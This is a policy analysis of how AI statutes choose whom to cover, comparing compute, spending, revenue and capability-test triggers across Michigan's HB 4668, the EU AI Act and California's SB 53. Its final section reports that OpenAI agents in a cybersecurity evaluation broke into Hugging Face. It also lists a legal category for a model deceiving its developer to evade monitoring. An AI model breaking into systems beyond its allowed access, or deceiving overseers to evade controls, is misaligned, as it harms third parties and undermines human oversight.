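This evidence suggests that statutes should treat high and low test scores differently. If testers have ruled out memorization, a high score is good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, so a statute could reasonably attach duties to it. A low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks that ability, so a statute shouldn't grant a lasting exemption based on one.

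### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover large AI developers without determining which of their models are dangerous. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The work must aim, expressly or foreseeably, to produce broad models with abilities comparable to or beyond typical human cognition. They offer the wording and the amount only as illustrations.

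A company knows its budget before it trains a model, so the duties can apply from the start of a project. The spending figures come from the company itself, but auditing accounts is a much older practice than testing AI models. The authors also expect this trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology.

The trigger would still cover Anthropic, even though most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations. If a tenth of its quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure went to the research described in the sample clause, the company would come close to the $1 billion threshold in three months.

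A trigger based on the company also covers risks that no single model creates. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a firm that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. Another firm might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would meet a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where one failed process can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to regulate them product by product.

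Officials also wouldn't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the law could require a company to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or offering to users.

A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that the trick would be easy to spot because so few firms are at the frontier.

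Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size because small organizations can build influential and possibly risky models, citing DeepSeek as an example. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. A size test could also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on advanced AI research would largely exclude such companies, but it does nothing about a dangerous model from a small firm.

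Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities could spread well beyond the leading companies. They reply that the leaders will still create special risks, so a law covering them will still be necessary. If a manageable number of smaller firms posed a particular danger, legislators could write a second company-based law for them. Beyond that, they consider strict limits on possessing or using powerful models, which they fear would threaten personal liberty, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit they have no very good answer.

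Their reply justifies covering large companies but doesn't justify exempting the rest. How much that exemption matters depends on how long small firms take to catch up. If the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and tenfold a year, then a year from now, matching the result of a $1 billion training run would cost about $100 million to $330 million, even if the price of compute stayed the same. A legislature that chose this trigger would have perhaps a few years to decide what to do about smaller firms.

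A proposal in Lawfare would also regulate by company, through a self-regulatory organization whose rules would legally bind every frontier AI developer. Members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The executive branch is considering such a body. Someone would still have to define "frontier developer", and the industry's organization would then write many of the rules.

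### Spending on compute: Michigan's bill

A bill in Michigan would use the cost of computing power as its trigger. Under the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), a large developer is one that meets both of these conditions:

- it has developed a foundation model using computing power worth at least $5 million;
- within the preceding 12 months, it has developed one or more foundation models using computing power worth at least $100 million in total.

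The bill values computing power at US cloud prices at the time the developer used it, so a company with its own data centres can't get under the threshold by reporting a low cost for its computing.

The second condition adds models together, so it covers some developers that a threshold for a single model would miss. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million, roughly the price in 2023. A company that trained ten models with 10^25 operations each would meet both conditions, even though each model was at a tenth of the American compute threshold. A company that trained one excellent model for $6 million, and nothing else that year, would meet only the first condition, so this trigger, too, would miss a small firm with a dangerous model.

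Michigan's bill counts only models that a company "has developed", so a newcomer could finish its first $100 million model before it had any duties under the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause has better timing because it also counts planned spending.

The bill also has no update clause. As computing gets cheaper, its thresholds correspond to a larger number of operations, as does the $100 million condition in SB 1047. This is the wrong direction for a legislature that wants to cover a fixed level of ability.

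The text also does not explain which computing counts toward a model's cost. A developer might leave out failed runs, abandoned versions or the models it used as teachers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models and discarded branches, since omitting them would let developers hide much of the development process. A dollar threshold needs the same accounting rules as a threshold based on operations, even though it looks simpler.

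The Michigan bill leaves many decisions to the companies that its trigger selects. Each company must publish a safety protocol, report every 90 days and pay for an outside audit every year. But the company sets the protocol's thresholds for intolerable risk, plans what to do if a model crosses one, and chooses the method for excluding models that it considers low-risk. The auditor checks whether the company followed the protocol, not whether the thresholds were sensible.

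Those duties were supposed to start on 1 January 2026. LegiList's bill-tracking page, *HB 4668*, shows the bill in a House committee on 19 March.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators start with the law's purpose and choose a measure that fits it. To protect start-ups, they could exempt companies below a certain headcount or revenue. To prevent misuse of a particular ability, they could test for that ability. If they fear disruption because many people depend on a model, they could count its users, much as the EU's Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users for online platforms. The developer of an openly downloadable model may not know how many people use it, though, so a regulator would need another way to monitor the market.

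They then apply three practical criteria: how early the quantity can be determined, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. They say compute does well on the first two. Risk tests are closer to most safety goals, but people disagree about which ones to trust.

No measure does well on every criterion, so Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone. If legislators use it, it may work best as an easy first filter to pick out developers for closer examination. Bommasani and colleagues also point to Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which lets the regulator consider measures such as benchmark results and numbers of users.

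### Compute first, then a test

The simplest combined trigger uses a compute threshold to select which models must be tested, then uses the test results to determine which developers face heavier duties. This spares developers of large but harmless models most of the burden. It also weakens the incentive to avoid looking for danger, because developers above the threshold have to test. They could still test half-heartedly, which is a reason to have someone else do the testing.

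Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A compute threshold catches 90 of the dangerous models and 400 of the 900 harmless ones. A test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, regardless of size.

| Trigger for the heavier duties | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 90 | 400 | 0 |
| Test alone | 80 | 90 | 1,000 |
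| Compute, then test | 72 | 40 | 490 |
| Either compute or test | 98 | 450 | 510 |

Requiring both conditions cuts the number of harmless models covered from 400 to 40, but it also misses 28 dangerous ones, compared with 10 for compute alone. Ten of the 28 fall below the compute threshold and are never tested, and the test misses the other 18. If models learned to recognize the test and it caught only half of the dangerous models it was given, the combined trigger would cover 45 dangerous models.

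Since the first stage leads only to a test, a legislature can set the compute threshold low. If a lower threshold caught all 100 dangerous models and 700 harmless ones, the combined trigger would cover 80 dangerous and 70 harmless models after 800 tests. That many tests would be practical if each were a quiz, but too costly if each were a laboratory trial with volunteers.

The two stages can also carry different duties. Developers have to protect a half-trained model from theft before anyone can test the finished one, so that duty has to depend on compute or on the company. Limits on release can depend on the test result. If the test misses a danger, the basic duties still apply to the model.

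SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a condition on company size. Its strictest duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this pairing as a way to spare smaller companies, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model, even if the model is above the compute threshold.

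Officials could also use capability tests to adjust the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt large training runs. It rejects capability tests as the main trigger because testers can't look for dangers that nobody has thought of, but it proposes using broad tests to keep a compute threshold current. If a new model trained with only 3 × 10^25 operations matched the score of an earlier model trained with 10^26, for example, officials could lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25. The threshold would then follow measured progress instead of forecasts. The paper proposes adding a substantial safety margin because tests are imprecise, and it leaves open which tests to use. An expert panel would lower the threshold much faster if it chose tests on which models were improving quickly.

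## The European Union: presumption, designation and delegated acts

The EU's AI Act combines several of these triggers. Training compute is the first filter, but a developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model that the filter missed. The Commission can also change the compute threshold without going back to the legislature. The Act therefore has more ways to adapt than the American state laws, but its threshold is still the 10^25 operations that negotiators agreed on in 2023.

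### Two ways into the category

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". The companies that put these models on the EU market, called providers, must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text with amendments up to 27 July 2026, places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

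The compute threshold belongs to the first route. If a provider used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Exceeding the threshold is therefore only evidence that a model meets the definition, which moves with the frontier. A model trained with fewer operations also meets the definition if it matches the best models of its time, and its provider must then notify the Commission. But without the presumption, the provider has to work out how its model compares with other providers' models.

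Article 52 sets out what happens next.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Provider | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the provider knows that it will |
| Accept or reject the provider's case for an exception | Commission | None |
| Send an alert about a model | Scientific panel of independent experts | None |
| Designate a model | Commission | None |
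| Reassess a designated model | Commission, at the provider's request | Provider must wait six months after the designation |

### When a company knows

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its two weeks to give notice start when it knows that the run will cross the threshold, so the deadline depends on what counts as knowing.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) is an external study of this question for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. A company usually plans its computing infrastructure three to twelve months before training, when its estimate of the total compute is still very uncertain. It then designs the model and runs small experiments to check how the design scales. Erben and colleagues would start the clock when the company commits its chips to the final run. One part of the study puts this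 a few days to two weeks before training, and another puts it three to four weeks before. Developers disclose little about their planning, so Erben and colleagues had to infer much of the timeline.

On the two-week estimate, a company that used its full two weeks to notify would send its notice on the day training began. A company that committed its chips only a few days before training could notify more than a week into the run and still be on time. Large runs take roughly two to six months, so the Commission would usually learn of the model well before release, but it would have little chance to influence how the company set up the training.

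The Commission's guidelines state that a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) adds that a company cannot assume a model is exempt because it is never released.

The notice has to include evidence that the model meets the condition. Erben and colleagues want two separate estimates of training compute. One uses the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully the company used them. The other uses the number of model parameters and training tokens. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, so the same model might come out at 8 × 10^24 operations by one and 1.5 × 10^25 by the other. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but a company that falsified both figures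 consistently would pass this check.

Providers have had to send these notices since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

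### The provider's rebuttal

A provider can argue in its notice that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the category. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

The provider must notify early, perhaps before the model exists, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it would then have trouble demonstrating anything about the model's risks. It could compare the planned design with existing models. That might work for a model that resembles last year's, but the provider of a novel design would have little to compare it with.

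The Center for Data Innovation describes the rebuttal as a chance to show that a model is less capable than the most advanced models. Because the threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations, more models above it should be able to pass that test as the frontier advances. Meta's Llama 3.1, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was close to the frontier in 2024 and is now far behind it. If Meta had to notify the Commission of an identical model today, it would have a good argument that the presumption was wrong.

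Article 52 treats such cases as exceptions. If the threshold stays the same, they could become common, and the Commission would have to read the arguments in each one. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If examining a model properly took four people three months, the unit could examine 36 models a year, with no time for other work. Epoch AI had already listed 33 models at or above the threshold by mid-2025.

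### Designation

The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption does not cover. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The panel must give reasons, but the Commission does not have to designate the model.

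Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use;
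- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight these criteria and, apart from the figure for business users, sets no thresholds for them. It lets the Commission designate a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. It also makes designation hard to predict. A company with a mediocre model and 15,000 business customers would meet the presumption about reach, but it could not tell from the annex whether that was enough for designation.

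Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure reach. It considers harms such as bias, which matter more when many people use a model. This theory of risk differs from the one behind the compute threshold, because a widely used model can spread a bias through millions of decisions even if it is much less capable than frontier models.

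A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission may then reassess the model, and if it keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

As worded, this right belongs only to providers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII. Article 52 has no matching provision for models that were classified through the compute presumption and later fell behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would be the most straightforward way to remove those models from the systemic-risk category.

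The Commission judges the rebuttals, makes the designations and hears the requests for reassessment. Providers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, but a case is likely to outlast the model's commercial life.

### The power to move the threshold

Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend the article's thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators, and Article 52(4) allows it to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission does both through delegated acts, which under the EU treaties can change only non-essential parts of a law.

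Article 51(3) is worded more firmly than most update clauses. The Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. Because the article sets no review date and no test of necessity, the Commission largely decides for itself when it must act.

The reference to the state of the art and the definition of high-impact capabilities together suggest that the category should follow the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of ability. That usually means raising the threshold as training runs grow, but it would mean lowering it if developers began to reach the frontier with smaller runs.

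Under Article 97, the Commission holds the power to adopt delegated acts for five years from 1 August 2024. The legislators restated this limit in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act passed in 2026. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the text that Parliament approved. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The period then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, opposes this at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke the power at any time, though delegated acts already in force would stay in force.

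Either Parliament or the Council can also veto a delegated act by objecting within three months of the Commission's notification, and either can extend this period by another three months. They can't amend the act, so a Parliament that wanted a threshold of 3 × 10^25 could only reject a proposal for 10^26 and hope for a better one.

### How fast the Commission could act

The three-month objection period takes up most of the time. Before it starts, the Commission must consult experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Revising and translating the text might take another four weeks if nobody inside the Commission resists. After the objection period, publication and entry into force could add about three weeks.

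That comes to about five and a half months from the published draft to a new threshold. If Parliament or the Council used its extension, the process would take about eight and a half months. At the fastest, it could take perhaps three months, because the act can enter into force early if both institutions confirm that they will not object. These estimates exclude the time needed to decide what the new threshold should be.

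The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The EU passed this amending law, which covers dozens of articles, in a little over eight months, unusually quick for EU legislation. The legislators were working against a deadline because they wanted to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems that were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

A delegated act would still be fast enough to be useful. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they roughly double in five and a half months, so a new threshold would be out of date by only a factor of two when it took effect. The current threshold has had three years to go out of date, and the procedure accounts for very little of that time.

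### What has happened since 2024

The Joint Research Centre began preparing for an update early. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies on how to classify general-purpose models. It published them in October 2025 (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The studies gave the Commission a concrete proposal, though they don't represent its position.

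Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought 10^25 already covered too many, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They also recommended reviewing twice a year how many models the threshold covered, how much recent models had improved and how much more efficient training had become.

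Erben and colleagues also considered setting the threshold by formula, for example at one tenth of the largest known training run, which would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. The threshold would then follow the frontier without any official having to act. But developers could not be sure of the threshold when they planned a run, and a leading company could move it by choosing what to disclose. If the company announced an enormous run, for example, the threshold would rise and some of its own smaller models might fall below it. Erben and colleagues tentatively preferred to have a permanent body of experts monitor the threshold continuously.

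The Omnibus gave the Commission an opportunity to propose a new compute threshold directly to the legislature. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) does not include a change to the threshold in its list of main measures. According to Euronews (2025), CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

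In February 2026 the news service MLex obtained an internal Commission document on the year's priorities. According to the law firm newsletter *AI View* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026), the document listed a delegated act to revise the threshold, tentatively scheduled for 2026. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the criteria for designating models by other means had moved down the list. It was unclear whether this ruled them out for the year. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) explains that where a law sets no date for such measures, the Commission can choose when to adopt them.

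Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold by April, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

Parliament voted for the Omnibus on 16 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. It added some new powers to the list in Article 97 but kept the five-year term and the objection period for the threshold. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models either. Enforcement therefore began in August with the original threshold.

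There is still no public sign of a delegated act. If the Commission adopted one on 31 December 2026, it would meet its tentative schedule, but the ordinary objection period would run until the end of March 2027.

### Leave it or move it

The first argument for leaving the threshold unchanged is predictability. Companies plan infrastructure up to a year ahead, so a change in the middle of a project could alter their duties after they had committed the money. As a partial remedy, Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator could publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, so that developers know roughly what to expect. This would help with gradual changes, but not with an emergency revision after a breakthrough.

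Supporters of the present threshold can also point out that providers may rebut the presumption. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the provider can explain why it is harmless, and the Commission can exempt it without changing the rule for everyone else. This is reasonable for a few unusual models but works poorly for a whole generation of ageing ones, because each provider has to prepare a case and the Commission has to answer it. Preparing a case would be a heavier burden for a small company than for Google.

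The main argument for raising the threshold is that a regulator with 36 evaluators will probably learn more from examining 15 frontier models closely than from examining 100 superficially. Society may also adapt to a given level of ability, for instance by using other AI models for defence, so that a model that was once worrying no longer needs the same scrutiny. But raising the threshold tenfold might not keep the list short for long. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will be above 10^26 at the start of 2027, already more than Erben and colleagues wanted to cover.

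Their recommendation also assumes that training compute is still growing faster than efficiency is improving, which now looks doubtful. They warned that the evidence was uncertain and thought the threshold might have to come down if efficiency gains pulled ahead. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is that efficiency is improving faster than training compute is growing. That estimate is too uncertain to prove that efficiency gains have pulled ahead, but it leaves much less reason to be confident in raising the threshold to 10^26.

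Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26 operations is stronger evidence against raising the European threshold to that level, which might have excluded some models that advanced the frontier. Some of the models could have higher totals in the EU than in Anthropic's own count, because the Commission's counting rules include synthetic data. Even so, raising the threshold tenfold now would be a considerable risk for a regulator that wants to cover the frontier.

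Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover more small, efficient models, but also many old and harmless ones. As abilities spread to cheaper models, Erben and colleagues would rely first on other parts of the law and lower the threshold only as a last resort. They regard designation as a backstop for models that the threshold misses.

The Act uses designation to cover dangerous models below the threshold, but this backstop needs work before regulators can rely on it heavily. The Commission postponed the more detailed criteria that would help companies predict designation, though it can still designate models under the current Annex XIII. If it raised the threshold before developing those criteria, more models would depend on designation, the least predictable part of the system.

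The evidence therefore supports keeping the 10^25 threshold for the moment and making it easier to leave the category. The Commission could, for example, publish benchmark scores below which it would normally accept a rebuttal. Article 51(3) already lets it add benchmarks and indicators. A provider of an ageing model could then make its case in a few pages, and the Commission could raise the scores each year as the frontier advanced. However, a low score is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so the Commission would have to keep the right to refuse a rebuttal.

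### An unused power

The Commission has not yet used Article 51(3) to change the 10^25 threshold, but that doesn't show that it thinks the threshold is right. Its staff had to write the enforcement procedures before August 2026, and the internal document put those at the top of the list. Experts also disagree about whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Both are plausible reasons for the delay, and the Commission has published nothing that shows which mattered more.

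The delay shows that a quick procedure is not enough to keep a threshold current. The Commission had the legal power, a detailed study from outside experts and requests from member states, and it could have finished the process in about half a year, but it had no deadline for a decision. The rules for high-risk systems had a deadline, and the EU rewrote them in time.

The legislature meant the 10^25 threshold to settle most cases automatically. But the threshold has stayed fixed, and as more models cross it and fall behind the frontier, their status increasingly depends on whether a provider argues for an exception and whether the Commission agrees. This gives the Commission more cases to decide individually each year, and Article 97 does not require it to report on its use of the delegated power until late 2028.

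## California: from agency rulemaking to a yearly recommendation

California has considered three update clauses for frontier AI. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to revise its threshold by regulation. An early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the state's Attorney General. The version that Newsom signed in September 2025 instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Legislature doesn't have to adopt them. California officials therefore have a deadline for reaching a view on the threshold, which the European Commission lacks, but they can't change the threshold themselves.

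### Three versions of the clause

SB 1047 made the Government Operations Agency, the parent body of the Department of Technology, responsible for updating the definition of a "covered model". The California Legislature's text of the bill required the agency to issue the first regulations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations before they took effect.

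The agency could have narrowed the law much more easily than widened it. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that only the Legislature could change that sum. If the price of computing had halved since 2023, $100 million would have bought 2 × 10^26 operations. Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 would then have shrunk coverage at once, but lowering it to 10^25 would still have left everything below about 2 × 10^26 uncovered, because no smaller model would have cost enough.

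In his veto message, Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then convened the working group that produced the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General's regulations would have defined the term instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, explains that the original threshold would stay in force until the Attorney General adopted a regulation, so a delay would not have left the term undefined.

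The Attorney General also could not use this power to cover developers that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General decided that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required the Attorney General to report promptly to the Legislature and propose a way to deal with them.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
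| Who acts | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Attorney General | Department of Technology |
| Form of the update | Regulation, required yearly | Regulation, allowed yearly | Recommendation, required yearly |
| Subject of the update | "Covered model" | "Large developer" | Three definitions |
| What only the Legislature can change | The $100 million training cost | The exclusion of smaller and less advanced developers | Everything |

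SB 1047 was the only version that would have required an official to make a legally binding decision by a set date. Under the July version, the Attorney General could have left the threshold at 10^26 indefinitely, much as the Commission has left the European threshold at 10^25.

### Why legislators removed the power

Legislators took the Attorney General's power out of SB 53 in amendments dated 5 September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

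The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The committee's list doesn't show which groups wanted which changes, so it isn't clear who objected to the rulemaking power. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry.

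The July version would have let the Attorney General decide which companies the law covered, and only the Attorney General could have sued them for breaking it. It was reasonable to object to one official holding both powers, but that was a reason to give the first power to a different agency. Nothing in the committee's explanation suggests that legislators thought a recommendation would keep the threshold more accurate than rulemaking would.

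Legislators left some rulemaking in the act, so they did not object to all regulations. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may adopt regulations designating federal laws, rules or guidance documents that meet certain conditions. The rulemaking power that legislators removed could have extended the act to more companies.

### What the department has to weigh

The enacted clause is short. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must assess recent evidence and recommend "whether and how" to update three definitions:

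- "frontier model", which should cover the leading models of the time;
- "frontier developer", which should cover companies that build such models and are among the leaders themselves;
- "large frontier developer", which should cover the frontier developers with ample resources.

The department must consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider how early and how easily a company can tell that it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. These last three considerations closely match the practical criteria in the *California Report*, so a department that took them seriously would hesitate to recommend a capability test, even one that tracked danger better than compute does.

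The department must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance and regulations. If a federal law or regulation contains a definition, the department "shall align" with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The July summary of the Attorney General's version mentioned federal thresholds only as something to consider, so the final wording gives the federal government more influence. By enacting a definition, Congress could in effect decide what the department recommends next, though the California Legislature would still have to enact the change.

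The department ordinarily approves and oversees the state's information technology projects. It asked the public for suggestions on each of the three definitions, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* states that it would review only those received before 1 June 2026. Those submissions could not have covered the Hugging Face break-in of July or Anthropic's December disclosure about its training compute. The department can still use later evidence, though, and the statute requires it to consider recent developments.

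The department also has little official data for assessing the 10^26 threshold. Frontier developers' public reports on new models must include details such as release date, languages and intended uses, but not training compute. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The department will have to rely on outside estimates and companies' voluntary disclosures to judge whether 10^26 still identifies frontier models.

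The larger purpose of SB 53 makes this gap more serious. In their November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues describe the law's "trust but verify" approach as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it makes companies produce evidence about risks for legislators to use later. The definitions determine which companies have to supply that evidence. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, its developer does not have to report on it, and the state has less evidence that the threshold is in the wrong place.

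Singer and colleagues list which companies the law should cover among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. This is a reason not to rely too much on yearly reviews, because companies build their compliance work around the first definition and other states copy it, which makes later changes harder. Some of the study's contributors have since joined companies with a stake in whom the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to it, is now at OpenAI.

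### At the frontier is not the same as dangerous

The statute partly settles which models the definitions should cover as AI advances. The department is supposed to keep the definitions focused on the leading models, rather than on every model above a fixed level of ability.

The statute doesn't say how to measure who is leading. Ranking models by ability would support a lower threshold, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26. Ranking them by the size of the training run would support a higher one. The department could defend either recommendation under the same sentence of the statute.

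Whichever measure the department picks, the wording excludes some dangerous models. If a start-up in 2030 cheaply matched a 2027 model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, the new model would be as dangerous as the old one but far behind the frontier. If the department followed its instructions, it would recommend a definition that excluded the new model.

Legislators knew this. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation. The July version of the bill also made an official responsible for identifying when that happened, but section 22757.14 contains no such duty. The department may raise the subject in its report but doesn't have to.

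The frontier test suits a law like SB 53, which mainly collects early warnings. It is much harder to defend if the state later restricts what developers may do, because an order to shut down a model should depend on how dangerous the model is, regardless of how it ranks against others.

### The $500 million test

SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about each new model at release, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer and has further duties. It must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow that framework, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly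 send the state a summary of risks from models it uses internally.

Revenue fits the department's practical criteria well. A company knows its revenue for the year by January, and accountants can check the figure. Counting affiliates' revenue also prevents a rich company from avoiding the threshold by putting its models into a subsidiary with little revenue.

The test works less well as a measure of resources. A start-up that had raised $3 billion from investors, sold nothing, and trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations could afford a safety team. But with no revenue, it would not have to explain how it would stop the model from helping someone build a weapon. If it kept the model for its own research, it would not have to publish a report on it, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to somebody else. The $100 million test in the July version would not have covered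 this company either.

The department could recommend adding an alternative test based on research spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. That would cover the start-up as soon as it began spending heavily. The recommendation would be within the department's instructions, because the statute aims to cover "well-resourced" developers and revenue is only one sign of resources.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that critics worry the sharp thresholds between tiers create a regulatory cliff. This was hardly a practical problem in October 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment found that analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

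### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation the evaluator METR published that August. The state's position was that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

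The definition of a "critical safety incident" is enough to explain this result. The act recognizes four kinds:

- somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

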